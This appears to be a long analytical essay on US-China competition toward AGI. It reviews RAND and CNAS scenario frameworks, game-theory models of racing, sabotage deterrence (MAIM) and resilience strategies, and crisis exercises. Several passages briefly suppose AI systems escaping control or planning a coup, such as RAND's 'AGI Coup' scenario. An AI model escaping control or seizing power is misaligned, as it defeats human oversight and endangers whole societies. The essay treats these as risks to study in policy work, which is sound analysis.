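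Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* disputes the view that China's government has little interest in AGI. It describes local AGI initiatives in Beijing and elsewhere from 2020 onward, and says that a national plan of August 2025 added AGI-linked targets to the country's modernization goals. It argues that Chinese leaders see frontier breakthroughs and the spread of AI through the economy as reinforcing each other. If so, the government's spending on factory robots does not show that it lacks interest in AGI.

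Much of this dispute is about translation. The Chinese term that Jamestown reads as "artificial general intelligence" can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much less demanding label that covers any modern chatbot. *PLA Daily Translation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection to the Jamestown analysis and adds that Xi Jinping's April 2025 Politburo study session on AI did not mention AGI. The objection is a good one, and it also applies to the Five-Year Plan if the plan uses the same term. But the ambiguity doesn't prove that "general-purpose AI" is the intended meaning.

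The skeptical case also rests on fewer people than it seems. The LessWrong post cites two researchers who reached similar conclusions, and one of them is Chan, who later testified to the House. The other, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, acknowledged that he had no insight into China's defense sector, where a secret program would most likely be.

Spending might be better evidence of ambitions than vocabulary, but it is hard to interpret. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending that four American companies had announced for 2026 at $650 billion. RAND's study, in mid-2025, reported tens of billions of dollars of private investment in China and a state fund of $8.2 billion for start-ups. The gap suggests different ambitions, but some of it may exist because American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy.

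China may also be trying to reach AGI through embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. *China's Embodied AI*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, treats this as a possible path to AGI. The reasoning, according to Il Quotidiano del Sud, is that machines that learn by acting might help researchers build "world models", internal representations of how the physical world behaves. American analysts who track only large language models could miss this work.

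The evidence supports Stokes's hedged conclusion better than either of the firmer ones. Chinese leaders probably don't organize their AI policy around AGI, but some Chinese developers want to build it. Outsiders can't tell how quickly the leaders would change their minds if they thought an American company was about to succeed.

### How CNAS connects AGI to power

RAND's futures begin with AGI's effects largely in place. CNAS spends more time on how a country would get from owning AGI to gaining any power from it, and identifies five mechanisms:

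- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information that people around the world see
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the others

This list makes it easier to identify the components of RAND's scenarios. The Authoritarian Advantage scenario combines several of them, with industrial robots replacing low-skilled labor in China while disinformation and unemployment cause unrest in America. The list also includes ways AGI could hurt the country that has it. A state could win the race to AGI and then lose power because its AGI malfunctioned or because mass unemployment turned its citizens against it.

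For any mechanism that adds to a country's power, Stokes argues, AGI has to carry out specific valuable tasks at a cost that compares well with the alternatives. Mitre's Senate testimony imagined a model equivalent to a million programmers. Suppose that running one programmer's worth of it cost $1,000 a day. (The prices here are invented.) Over 250 working days, the full million would cost

1,000,000 × 250 × $1,000 = $250 billion.

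If equally good human programmers charged $800 a day, a government using the model would get faster work and more programmers but save no money. If the model cost $100 a day, the bill would fall to $25 billion, and the government could give a team of excellent programmers to every office that wanted one. The model's abilities would be the same in both cases, so a test of them would not measure most of what mattered.

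This argument is strongest for ordinary work, which people could do instead, and weaker for tasks that people can't do at any price. If AGI could design a decisive weapon that no human team could, its running costs would hardly matter. Stokes's claim that conversion could sometimes prove unworkable is therefore easier to accept for economic growth than for the worst military surprises.

CNAS then divides the future into four phases, and the choices change from one to the next. In the first, both countries are pursuing AGI. In the second, one is about to achieve it. In the third, only one has it, and in the fourth, both do. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud, Stokes considers increasingly risky responses for the country that is behind, from diplomacy and faster work at home to cyber operations and finally military strikes.

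Stokes doubts that the last of these would work, because an AGI system might run in many places or be easy to copy, leaving no obvious target. After a newspaper headline suggested that he favored bombing, he explained on X that analyzing an option is not the same as recommending it. He is more explicit about theft, and wants Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China develops AGI first. He notes that American intelligence agencies have not organized themselves to gather technical secrets on that scale for decades.

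The phases are a clearer guide than RAND's grid to what a government should do next, provided the government can tell which phase it is in. Stokes admits that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved. He also thinks AI is in many respects harder to monitor than a nuclear program, because chips, data centers, electricity and skilled staff all have civilian uses. CNAS's loose definition of AGI adds to the problem, because if today's best American and Chinese models meet it, the world is already in the last phase.

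### A one-year American lead in both frameworks

Suppose that an American company builds AGI and everyone agrees that the best Chinese developer will need another year. A year is a generous estimate of the American lead. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article from the spring of 2026, says that the United States was once thought to be more than a year ahead but that the gap had shrunk to two or three months. Even Anthropic, an American developer with an interest in tighter controls on China, says that Chinese labs' models are not far behind in intelligence, though it sees a substantial American lead in computing power.

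In RAND's grid, the year's lead puts the world in the row where one actor is ahead. It most obviously matches The New '90s, where rivals are more than a year behind in creating AGI and years behind in using it. The same lead could also start Mushroom Cloud Computing if Beijing decided the lead would become permanent, or turn into The AGI Coup if the American system escaped control. It might even end in something like Authoritarian Advantage, since China succeeds in that scenario by using AGI across society, which a country could do with a slightly older model.

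A planner who wanted The New '90s would therefore try to protect the conditions that make it possible by working closely with the companies, guarding their computers against theft and keeping advanced chips out of China. In this scenario, AI is better at attack than defense, so the government controls its development directly and decides not to spread it widely.

CNAS's framework puts the same lead in the third phase, where one country has AGI and the other does not, and treats it as about a year in which to turn the technology into power before China catches up. Here the time it takes to put AGI to use matters as much as the lead itself. If *L* is the American lead in building AGI, *U* the time the United States then needs to put it to use, and *C* the time China needs, the American head start in using AGI is

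*L* + *C* − *U*.

If the United States builds AGI 12 months before China and each country needs 24 months to put it to use, the United States starts using it 12 months earlier. If China needs only 9 months and the United States still needs 24, the result is 12 + 9 − 24 = −3, and China starts using AGI three months earlier despite having built it a year later. (These delays are invented too.) The Cipher Brief makes much the same argument about existing AI, saying that the economic advantage goes to whoever spreads it through industry first and that China is probably doing this faster.

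The two frameworks therefore lead to different advice on how freely to share AGI at home. Tight government control may preserve the lead, but it would probably lengthen *U*, because every ministry and factory would have to wait for permission. The CNAS framework favors putting the system to useful work quickly. RAND's planner can reasonably answer that export controls also lengthen *C*, because running AGI for a whole economy takes many chips, and a country short of them will be slow to use what it has built. Which advice is better depends mainly on how dangerous it would be to let many people use the system. If an attacker with a copy could shut down a power grid, tight control would be worth a few months' delay.

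They also differ about what happens afterward. The New '90s is an end state, and a reader could easily conclude that the goal is to reach it. In CNAS's next phase, China has AGI too. On that view, Washington should spend part of its year on talks with Beijing about how two countries with AGI might avoid a war or an accident, while it still has something to offer. This seems the more useful way to think about a lead of only a year. RAND's version would make more sense if the lead were likely to grow, for example because AGI was speeding up American research.

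### Hidden assumptions and missing futures

Scenario studies are most useful when they make people write down their assumptions. Many policymakers hope for the democratic coalition in RAND's scenario, and Pavel and colleagues list what it would require. The United States has to keep its lead in research and talent, AGI has to make enough money to keep investors interested, allies have to cooperate on restricting chips, and the systems have to be reliable. Being ahead also has to bring a real advantage, which Pavel and colleagues say is unclear because a fast follower might get most of the benefits. People who argue for winning the race to AGI rely on that last assumption, usually without stating it.

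Listing the assumptions also helps to correct for the effect of a good story. A detailed future is easier to imagine than a vague one and so tends to seem likelier, although every added detail makes it less probable. If each of the five assumptions had a 70 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all five would be

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17,

or about one in six. In reality they are probably linked, since a country with the best researchers is also more likely to attract investors, and that would raise the figure somewhat. It would still be well below the 70 percent that a reader might carry away from any one of them.

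Pavel and colleagues explain what each future assumes but seldom give signposts. An official would need to know what to look for, and by when, to tell whether the world is moving toward The Wild Frontier rather than Cold War 2. One possible signpost is the price of training a leading model, since The Wild Frontier requires AGI to be cheap.

The larger limitation is that the futures depend on which factors the authors choose. Kritik Bakış's essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* also describes eight worlds, but derives them from three questions with two answers each. The first is whether AI progress leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability that can improve itself, or to systems that remain limited and uneven. In the superintelligence worlds, even a narrow lead could be decisive. That distinction would matter a great deal to the planner with a one-year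 lead, and neither of RAND's axes captures it.

Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* includes a future called "Plateau", in which AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow work. RAND's study leaves out this possibility because it assumes that AGI is possible and transformative. AI development does stop in one of its futures, the Corked Bottle, but only because people choose to stop it. In a plateau, a government that had taken control of its AI industry to guard a breakthrough would have disrupted the industry for nothing, while one that had concentrated on putting existing systems to use would have done rather well. A policy that does well in all eight of RAND's futures could still be a mistake if AI plateaus.

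Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are not comprehensive and may share the blind spots of the interviewees, who were mostly AI experts. A group of labor economists or Chinese diplomats would probably have produced a different grid of scenarios. A larger panel of AI experts would not have fixed the problem, because its members would tend to overlook the same things.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on a 2025 workshop, found that governments must prepare for the full range of AI development, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. But no government can fund preparations for every possibility, and choosing among them requires estimating their probabilities, which the scenario method leaves out.

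The changes that AI makes possible could also be so large that people would have trouble imagining them. RAND (2025) raises this concern in the proceedings of a workshop on backcasting, a method in which people start from an imagined future and work back to the present. The organizers responded by adding a good deal of history, to give participants real upheavals to reason from. That probably helps, although The AGI Coup assumes that a nonhuman intelligence plans the upheaval, and history has no example of that.

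## Game theory and deterrence arguments

Two governments may both fear an AGI race and still end up in one. Game theorists explain how by listing each side's options and how much it values each outcome, then working out what each would choose. RAND researchers have published at least three such models of the AGI race since late 2025. Their colleagues, and some outsiders, have argued about the same problem using Cold War analogies.

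### A race between two states

Suppose two states each choose between holding back and racing, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better. Each cell lists State 1's payoff first, then State 2's.

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| State 1 races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

State 1 does better by racing whatever State 2 does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if State 2 holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if State 2 races. The same is true for State 2, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. Neither state has to be aggressive or confused to end up there, and a mere promise to hold back doesn't help, since each would gain by breaking it.

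Now suppose that racing can cause an accident, and let *c* be a racer's expected loss (the size of the loss times its probability). A lone racer gets 5 − *c*, and two racers get 1 − *c* each. When *c* is below 1, both states still race. When *c* is between 1 and 2, each state does better to race if its rival holds back, but to hold back if its rival races, because 0 is more than 1 − *c*. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. When *c* is above 2, each state does better to hold back whatever its rival does.

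That is encouraging, but it assumes that an accident hurts only the state that raced. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that escaped control would probably cross borders. If one state's racing harms both by *c*, the state that holds back while its rival races gets −*c* instead of 0, and joining the race is better by 1 no matter how large *c* is. When *c* is above 2, this version has two stable outcomes, in which either both states hold back or both race. Each state would hold back if it were sure the other would too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, discusses how a change in payoffs can produce this kind of game, known as a stag hunt.

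The states can also escape the dilemma without any fear of accidents if much less depends on who wins. With *c* back at zero, the lone racer's payoff might fall from 5 to 2.5, and the payoff of the state left behind might rise from 0 to 2. Holding back would then give a state 3 rather than 2.5 if its rival holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if its rival races. Each state would do best by holding back whatever its rival does, even without a treaty.

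### When the danger outweighs the prize

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is RAND's version of this game. RAND announced it in a newsletter, *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, on December 4, 2025. The model has two countries, exactly one of which will develop AGI. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk, so restraint means proceeding more carefully rather than stopping.

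The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B* from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss of *c* from misuse, loss of control and war.

By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Coming first is worth *A* − *B* more than coming second, so it gains

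(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. With invented values of *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 60 = 18. Two countries at the baseline pace expect 70 each. If *c* is 10, a country that accelerates alone expects 78, so both are tempted to accelerate. If *c* is 25, it expects 63, so neither has a reason to accelerate first.

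Even then, both countries might race. Once one of them accelerates, the other faces the loss of 25 anyway and can only improve its odds by joining in. Two governments that fear the catastrophe more than they want the prize could therefore race into it because each expects the other to race. This is why Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize ways for the countries to check on each other.

The result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no further danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among those that future work could change. If a second racer instead brings both countries a further expected loss of *d*, joining the race is worthwhile only if *d* is less than 18. Two rushed projects are probably more dangerous than one, since there are two systems to lose control of and less time to learn from either. If *d* is greater than 18, a country should proceed carefully even when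 its rival doesn't. The published model can't reach that conclusion because it assumes that *d* is zero.

Abraham and colleagues describe the model as mathematically neutral, meaning that people on either side of the debate can put in their own values. This is true of the algebra but not of all the model's structure. For instance, they define AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI, which makes a large gap between first and second place more plausible than it would be if AGI arrived gradually. They acknowledge that a country might do better by coming second, as a fast follower that avoids the pioneer's costs. In that case *A* − *B* is negative and the reason to hurry disappears.

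### Why restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer

Governments can reconsider from year to year whether to race or hold back, so each can punish the other for cheating. The threat of punishment doesn't sustain cooperation if both sides know when the last round will be. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both sides race in it. That removes any reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. If the end is uncertain, cooperation can survive as long as both sides care enough about the future.

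AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues let *p* be the chance that AGI does *not* arrive in a given round. Until it does, the countries collect returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each gets *C* per round if both hold back and *D* if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets *F*. They then consider a "grim trigger" agreement, in which each country holds back until the other accelerates and from then on accelerates for good. Rearranged slightly, their condition for the agreement to hold is

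*c* + [*p* / (1 − *p*)](*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

The left side is the safety from the catastrophe and the better returns of a peaceful rivalry that a cheater gives up. The right side is what it gains from one round's head start. This example uses the same values as before, with *c* = 10, and sets *C* = 3, *D* = 1 and *F* = 5.

| Chance of AGI in each round | What a cheater gives up | What a cheater gains | Does restraint hold? |
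|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.0 | 5.4 | Yes |
| 50% | 12.0 | 11.0 | Barely |
| 80% | 10.5 | 15.2 | No |

A single-round game with these values would be a prisoner's dilemma, so repetition helps cooperation here. But an agreement that looks secure while AGI is distant can fail when AGI is close, even if nobody's intentions have changed.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon (2026), models two states that each decide how closely to oversee their own AI industry and then interact repeatedly until AGI arrives. In each period, a state can comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. Sytsma and Moon find that a state that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that it is complying. Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, because the cheater would suffer too, but it doesn't deter cheating aimed at reaching AGI first. Only the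 risk of detection can deter that, and it deters less as AGI approaches because little time remains for punishment.

Restraint is harder if AGI could arrive within a few years, because the people who most want an agreement also have the least time to make one that works. Sytsma and Moon recommend preparing now, with domestic registries of computing power, licensing, audits and incident reports, and with verification technology that doesn't expose secrets. They also want instruments that make a country's treatment after AGI depend on how it behaved before. One example might be a promise to share the benefits only with countries that complied, although it is hard to see why the winner would keep such a promise once it no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

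They also suggest helping a rival build its own oversight, since any agreement depends on the less willing of the two. In the model, the United States gains from Chinese audits because it can hold back without having to guess what China is doing, though an American official might reasonably be reluctant to pay for them.

### Sabotage and cumulative risk

In Abraham and colleagues' game, the hostile move is to go faster. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also allows states to try to slow each other down. Its first game is a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which their economies grow fastest if both cooperate. Sabotage is each side's best action whatever the other does, so the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

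Root then adds three complications:

- "wonder weapons", which an AGI breakthrough might make possible
- repeated play
- the option of a preemptive strike

Each of them makes the competition fiercer and less stable. Repeated play has this effect here, although it made restraint possible in the table above. Both results can be right, because repetition supports cooperation only if a state that has been cheated will still be able to hit back. A state that expects its rival to acquire a disarming weapon can't count on that, so repetition gives it more occasions to worry.

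Root's last version includes dangers that build up over time, from misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to other actors. A small risk can become a large one in this way. If each year of racing carried a 2 percent chance of catastrophe (another invented figure), the chance over twenty years would be

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. Twenty years of racing would also bring twenty years of gains, so adding up the risk does not by itself make racing a mistake. The difference is that a catastrophe could also end all the gains of later years. A government that looks only one year ahead would miss most of that loss.

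Root finds that cumulative risk could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation, a more modest goal than ending the race. Washington and Beijing could work together to keep AGI from terrorists and smaller states while still competing with each other, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty during their own arms race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. Its model predicts a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect to lose by it, because letting the rival lead would be worse. The invented game with a shared accident loss shows how this can happen. If *c* is 4, two racers get −3 each, but a state that holds back while its rival races gets −4. Both would get 3 if they held back together, but neither can do better by stopping alone. The paper concludes that voluntary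 pauses are unlikely to work because they do not change the payoffs.

At *c* = 4, however, mutual restraint is also stable in the invented game. A lone racer would get 5 − 4 = 1, so a state has no reason to break a pause if it believes the other side is keeping it. A pause could succeed if each side could verify that the other had stopped. The danger alone doesn't determine whether the states reach the outcome Root hopes for or end up in the suicide region.

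*Strategic Preemption* also presents its model as an explanation of why the United States and China are speeding up when, according to the usual theory of investment under uncertainty, they should wait. But leaders who think AGI is fairly safe would speed up too, so the speed of their AI programs doesn't show whether they are fatalistic or optimistic about the risk.

There is a little evidence of actual cooperation. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) cites a November 2024 agreement between the two countries' leaders that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. The agreement shows that the two governments can agree when both see the danger. Neither probably gave up much, though, since few leaders want AI to control their nuclear weapons. An agreement to develop AGI more slowly would be much harder to reach.

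### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Sabotage is the problem in Root's first game, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats the threat of sabotage as a source of stability. The paper predicts that AI will reach superintelligence and argues that no great power would let a rival build such a system to dominate everyone else. It would sabotage the project, perhaps with a covert cyberattack or, as a last resort, a strike on the data center. If every state knows this, none should try to gain dominance this way.

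They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, on the model of mutual assured destruction, and say that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend clear steps of escalation, data centers far from cities, and enough transparency for states to see what their rivals are doing. (Schmidt is also the chair of SCSP.)

In the original game, the lone racer expected a payoff of 5. If successful sabotage would leave it with nothing, and *s* is the chance that its rival attempts sabotage and succeeds, racing alone is worth 5(1 − *s*). This is less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint once *s* passes 0.4. If the racer thinks its rival has a 60 percent chance of attempting sabotage and a 60 percent chance of succeeding if it tries, *s* is only 0.36, so the racer goes ahead.

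The threat also has to be more reliable when AGI is worth more. If sole possession were worth 50 instead of 5, *s* would have to exceed 0.94. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes a similar objection without the math, arguing that the first-mover advantage in AGI is so large that nuclear-style deterrence breaks down and each side rushes to deploy an unfinished system before the other can. This objection is strongest if one accepts MAIM's own premise that superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest. In that case, a threat that might fail one time in five wouldn't be enough to stop a determined government.

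The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also loose. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, and everyone can tell whether an attack has happened. MAIM requires a state to act before its rival has done any harm, based on intelligence about what a computer program may soon be able to do. Such an attack would resemble a raid on an unfinished reactor more than a retaliatory strike. The attacker would also have to distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial training run in a similar building.

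In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND's AGI center, Mazarr doesn't find the threat credible and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are more sympathetic. They think deterrence deserves further study because it could prevent a race and hold AI at whatever level it had reached, at least for a while. But they worry that AI will improve surveillance until covert sabotage becomes infeasible. A state that wanted to uphold the threat might then have to consider firing missiles at a data center in a nuclear-armed country.

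Defenders of MAIM can reply that states have many options short of missiles, and that a racer must consider even an uncertain threat. This is probably true of minor sabotage. A government could plausibly corrupt a training run or damage a power supply without starting a war. But such attacks mostly cause delays, and a delay of a few months matters little unless the attacker can keep repeating it. States would be most willing to use these milder attacks, and their threats to use ones that might stop a project are the least credible.

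### Riding out a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller want to make it less disastrous to be behind in the race, rather than threaten the leader. Their AGI Rideout strategy aims to get the United States through the arrival of advanced AI without a war or some other strategic disaster. It does not try to win the race or restrict the pace of AI.

The name comes from nuclear planning, where a force that could "ride out" an attack was tough enough that leaders didn't have to respond as soon as someone launched a weapon at them. In the 1950s, the superpowers feared that a surprise attack could disarm them. By the late 1960s, they had arsenals that could survive one, and crises became less intense because leaders no longer had to shoot first or lose the ability to shoot. Frelinger, who started out at RAND as a nuclear analyst, said on RAND's podcast that "time is an asset". A leader who has time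 to wait can find out whether an alarm is false.

Frelinger and Mueller compare the path to AGI to shooting the rapids rather than rowing in a regatta. The crew has to survive the river as well as finish first, and it doesn't control the current. They think governments have limited influence over the technology, and that the transition may last much longer than people imagine because AI will advance unevenly across uses.

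In practice, the strategy mainly involves making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack would not halt American progress, and developing ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives rivals. Mueller's chapter in the volume that RAND and Perry World House commissioned explains more fully what resilience could involve. He groups the ways to prevent attacks on AGI projects into denial, punishment and reassurance. Denial means hardening or concealing facilities and making them able to recover. Punishment means threatening to retaliate, and reassurance means offering transparency or shared technology so that a rival prefers peace. Mueller points out that a victim may not know who carried out a cyberattack or an assassination, which makes it hard to threaten retaliation. Denial works even when the attacker is unknown, so it seems the soundest basis for the strategy.

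If Rideout succeeded, it would change the game as the last version of the invented example did. A country that could withstand a rival's AI-enabled weapons and pressure would get 2 instead of 0 when it fell behind, and the rival's payoff from leading would fall from 5 to 2.5. This would also weaken the motive to strike, since a country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to risk a war to prevent it. In Abraham and colleagues' model, raising the second country's payoff *B* from 40 to 80 would cut the gain from accelerating alone from 18 to 6. An expected accident loss of 10, previously too small to deter acceleration, would then be enough to make mutual restraint stable.

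Rideout conflicts with MAIM more than their shared Cold War vocabulary suggests. MAIM works only if AI projects remain vulnerable to sabotage, while Rideout would protect them. A government that hardens its data centers makes it harder for a rival to stop its project, so the rival may prepare a heavier attack or strike before the work is finished. Rideout still seems safer than MAIM, because hardened data centers are useful even if the adversary misjudges American resolve. If the adversary doesn't believe a sabotage threat, Washington has to either back down or carry it out.

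But the analogy with the 1960s has limits. Missile submarines could hide in the ocean, and a few surviving warheads were enough to devastate an attacker. No comparable system would protect a country from a rival's AGI. The United States might have to defend its power grid, computer networks, armed forces and public debate against capabilities that nobody has yet seen. The strategy would therefore have to achieve the figure of 2 for the country that falls behind, rather than assume it, at a cost that is hard to estimate.

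A problem also arises if only one side becomes resilient. Suppose the United States does and China doesn't. The United States now gets 2 when it falls behind, and China gets only 2.5 for racing alone. China still gets 0 when it falls behind, and the United States still gets 5 for racing alone. If both hold back, the United States is tempted to race, and if it does, China prefers to race too. The United States would then rather hold back and rely on its defenses, after which China also prefers to hold back. The cycle then starts again, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. Both superpowers acquired survivable forces in the Cold War, and stability in an AGI race would probably also require the United States to tolerate, or even welcome, a China that could ride out an American lead, which few politicians in Washington would find easy to defend.

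### How bad it would be to come second

These models can show what follows from given payoffs. They can also show that an argument is inconsistent, such as the claim that AGI brings total dominance but a modest threat of sabotage will deter people from seeking it. They can't show whether the country that comes second gets a payoff of 0 or 2, because that depends on facts about weapons, economies and politics that the modeler has to supply.

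In his chapter in the Perry World House volume, James Fearon argues that AGI would not free states from their vulnerability to nuclear attack. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy or disable practically all of its weapons at once, with a plan it could never test in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver a bomb. A perfect defense against retaliation would face similar obstacles. So even if AGI gave a country an enormous economic and conventional military lead, that country could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

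If Fearon is right, China and the United States both have some protection against the worst consequences of losing the race, so the loser's payoff is well above what the most alarming accounts assume. He sees a greater danger in AGI that helps small groups make weapons of mass destruction and lets people undermine whole societies through mass subversion. Both powers might share these losses, which makes them more like *c* than like a prize for the winner.

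The argument that nuclear weapons would deter a country with AGI is persuasive for invasion but weaker for lesser harms. Nuclear weapons would not stop such a country from taking over world markets or pressuring a rival over disputed territory. They also do not protect countries that lack them, such as Taiwan. A superintelligent system might find a new way to disarm a nuclear opponent, but the country using it would have to stake its survival on an untested plan.

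Mueller objects that leaders may not believe Fearon, and that fear of a disarming first strike could start a war even if such a strike were technically infeasible. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, adds in his chapter that the superpowers had years to develop stable nuclear doctrines, while AI can change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Fearon's argument is therefore most useful if officials accept it before a crisis.

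The contributors also disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the greatest danger lies in the long period before AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals have or intend. A quick and fairly transparent transition would shorten that period, and AGI might then help leaders forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger because competitors cut corners. He reports that outside testers now get a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months.

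Kreps's argument depends heavily on the assumption that governments can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. She concedes that a state that is transparent while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and racing faster would not solve it. Her estimate that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away also makes the period of ambiguity look long. Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. On his timeline, the ambiguity would end soon anyway, so there would be little reason to accept more risk to shorten it.

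Brundage also offers some of the few direct observations in this debate of how competitors respond to one another. He notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said the company might relax its safeguards if others did. These are conditional strategies much like those in the repeated games, and they suggest that the companies would maintain higher standards if they could trust their rivals to do the same. They are not evidence about governments, however, and a company may blame a competitor for something it wanted to do anyway.

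That kind of trust requires verification. Brundage thinks this is partly feasible because only a few firms make the most advanced chips and large data centers are hard to hide, but knowing where chips are doesn't reveal what they are used for. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more doubtful, arguing that military and civilian AI are so entangled that inspectors would need deep access to a country's military and commercial secrets, which would make traditional arms control impractical. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on visible differences between military and civilian systems, such as watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to valuable markets.

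A cartel might help states see what weapons they faced, which would reduce the fear that leads to preventive strikes. It would do less to restrain the race to AGI, because a company could train the most dangerous system in the world on properly labeled civilian hardware.

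## Crisis exercises and surveys of practitioners

If AGI arrives, officials will act on their beliefs about who gains from it and how much time they have. Game theorists have to assume those beliefs, but researchers can also try to discover them. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, RAND watches people handle an invented crisis. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that studies security risks from new technology.

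A crisis exercise brings together people who know things that an analyst inventing the same crisis alone would have to guess, such as how the Treasury would react, and makes them try to agree on advice within a couple of hours. The points they can't agree on are often the useful part. RAND's 26 interviews for its scenario study were with one expert at a time, so the experts didn't have to reach agreement.

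A survey shows what percentage of a described group holds a view, whereas an analyst's impression of what officials think tends to come from the officials the analyst knows. People may also admit doubts in a confidential questionnaire that they would not raise in a meeting.

### How a "Day After AGI" exercise works

RAND researchers developed the "Day After" exercise format and used it to study nuclear proliferation. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, they then adapted it to information warfare, using an imagined conflict between Iran and the United States over Saudi Arabia. They ran that exercise six times between January and June 1995, revising it as they went because their aim was to refine their ideas rather than to measure opinion.

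In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the AGI version of the exercise. They doubt that the government will settle its AGI policy in advance, because the effects could be very large but their form is unknown. They expect policy to develop through responses to incidents. Each scenario, such as a Chinese program to build AGI within a year, is therefore both an acute crisis for the United States and a sign of how AI is transforming the world.

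A session takes two hours:

1. Ten to 16 players, who need no preparation, meet as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. (In some runs, players simply speak as themselves.)
2. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's, and answers questions.
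3. The players discuss what the crisis means, consider courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a response to the president.
4. The expert presents a second turn, in which the crisis usually gets worse, and the players advise the president again.
5. The facilitator asks what they now think of their earlier advice. Some groups also work backward to what the government could have done beforehand.

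Notetakers record which issues the advice depended on, which capabilities players wished they had, and which plans, or "playbooks", someone should already have written. RAND analysts compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario and write an after-action report.

This last step leaves much to the analysts' judgment, since notetakers record needs that the discussion implies as well as those that players state. If players spend ten minutes arguing about whether a company is exaggerating, for example, a notetaker may reasonably infer that the government needs a better way to test AI models, even if no player said so.

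RAND also writes both turns in advance, so China can't react to what the players decide in the first. The exercise can therefore show how people reason about a plan, but not whether the plan would have worked. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July exercise in which a bipartisan group from two House committees played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. An active opponent can expose a bad plan, but only to the extent that it behaves like the real one. CNAS's proposed exercise on stopping a Chinese AGI effort would need a similar opponent, because so much would depend on how Beijing responded.

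### The Two Moonshots exercise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), published in October 2025, was the first after-action report in the series. It covers six runs, which would mean 60 to 96 participants at 10 to 16 players each.

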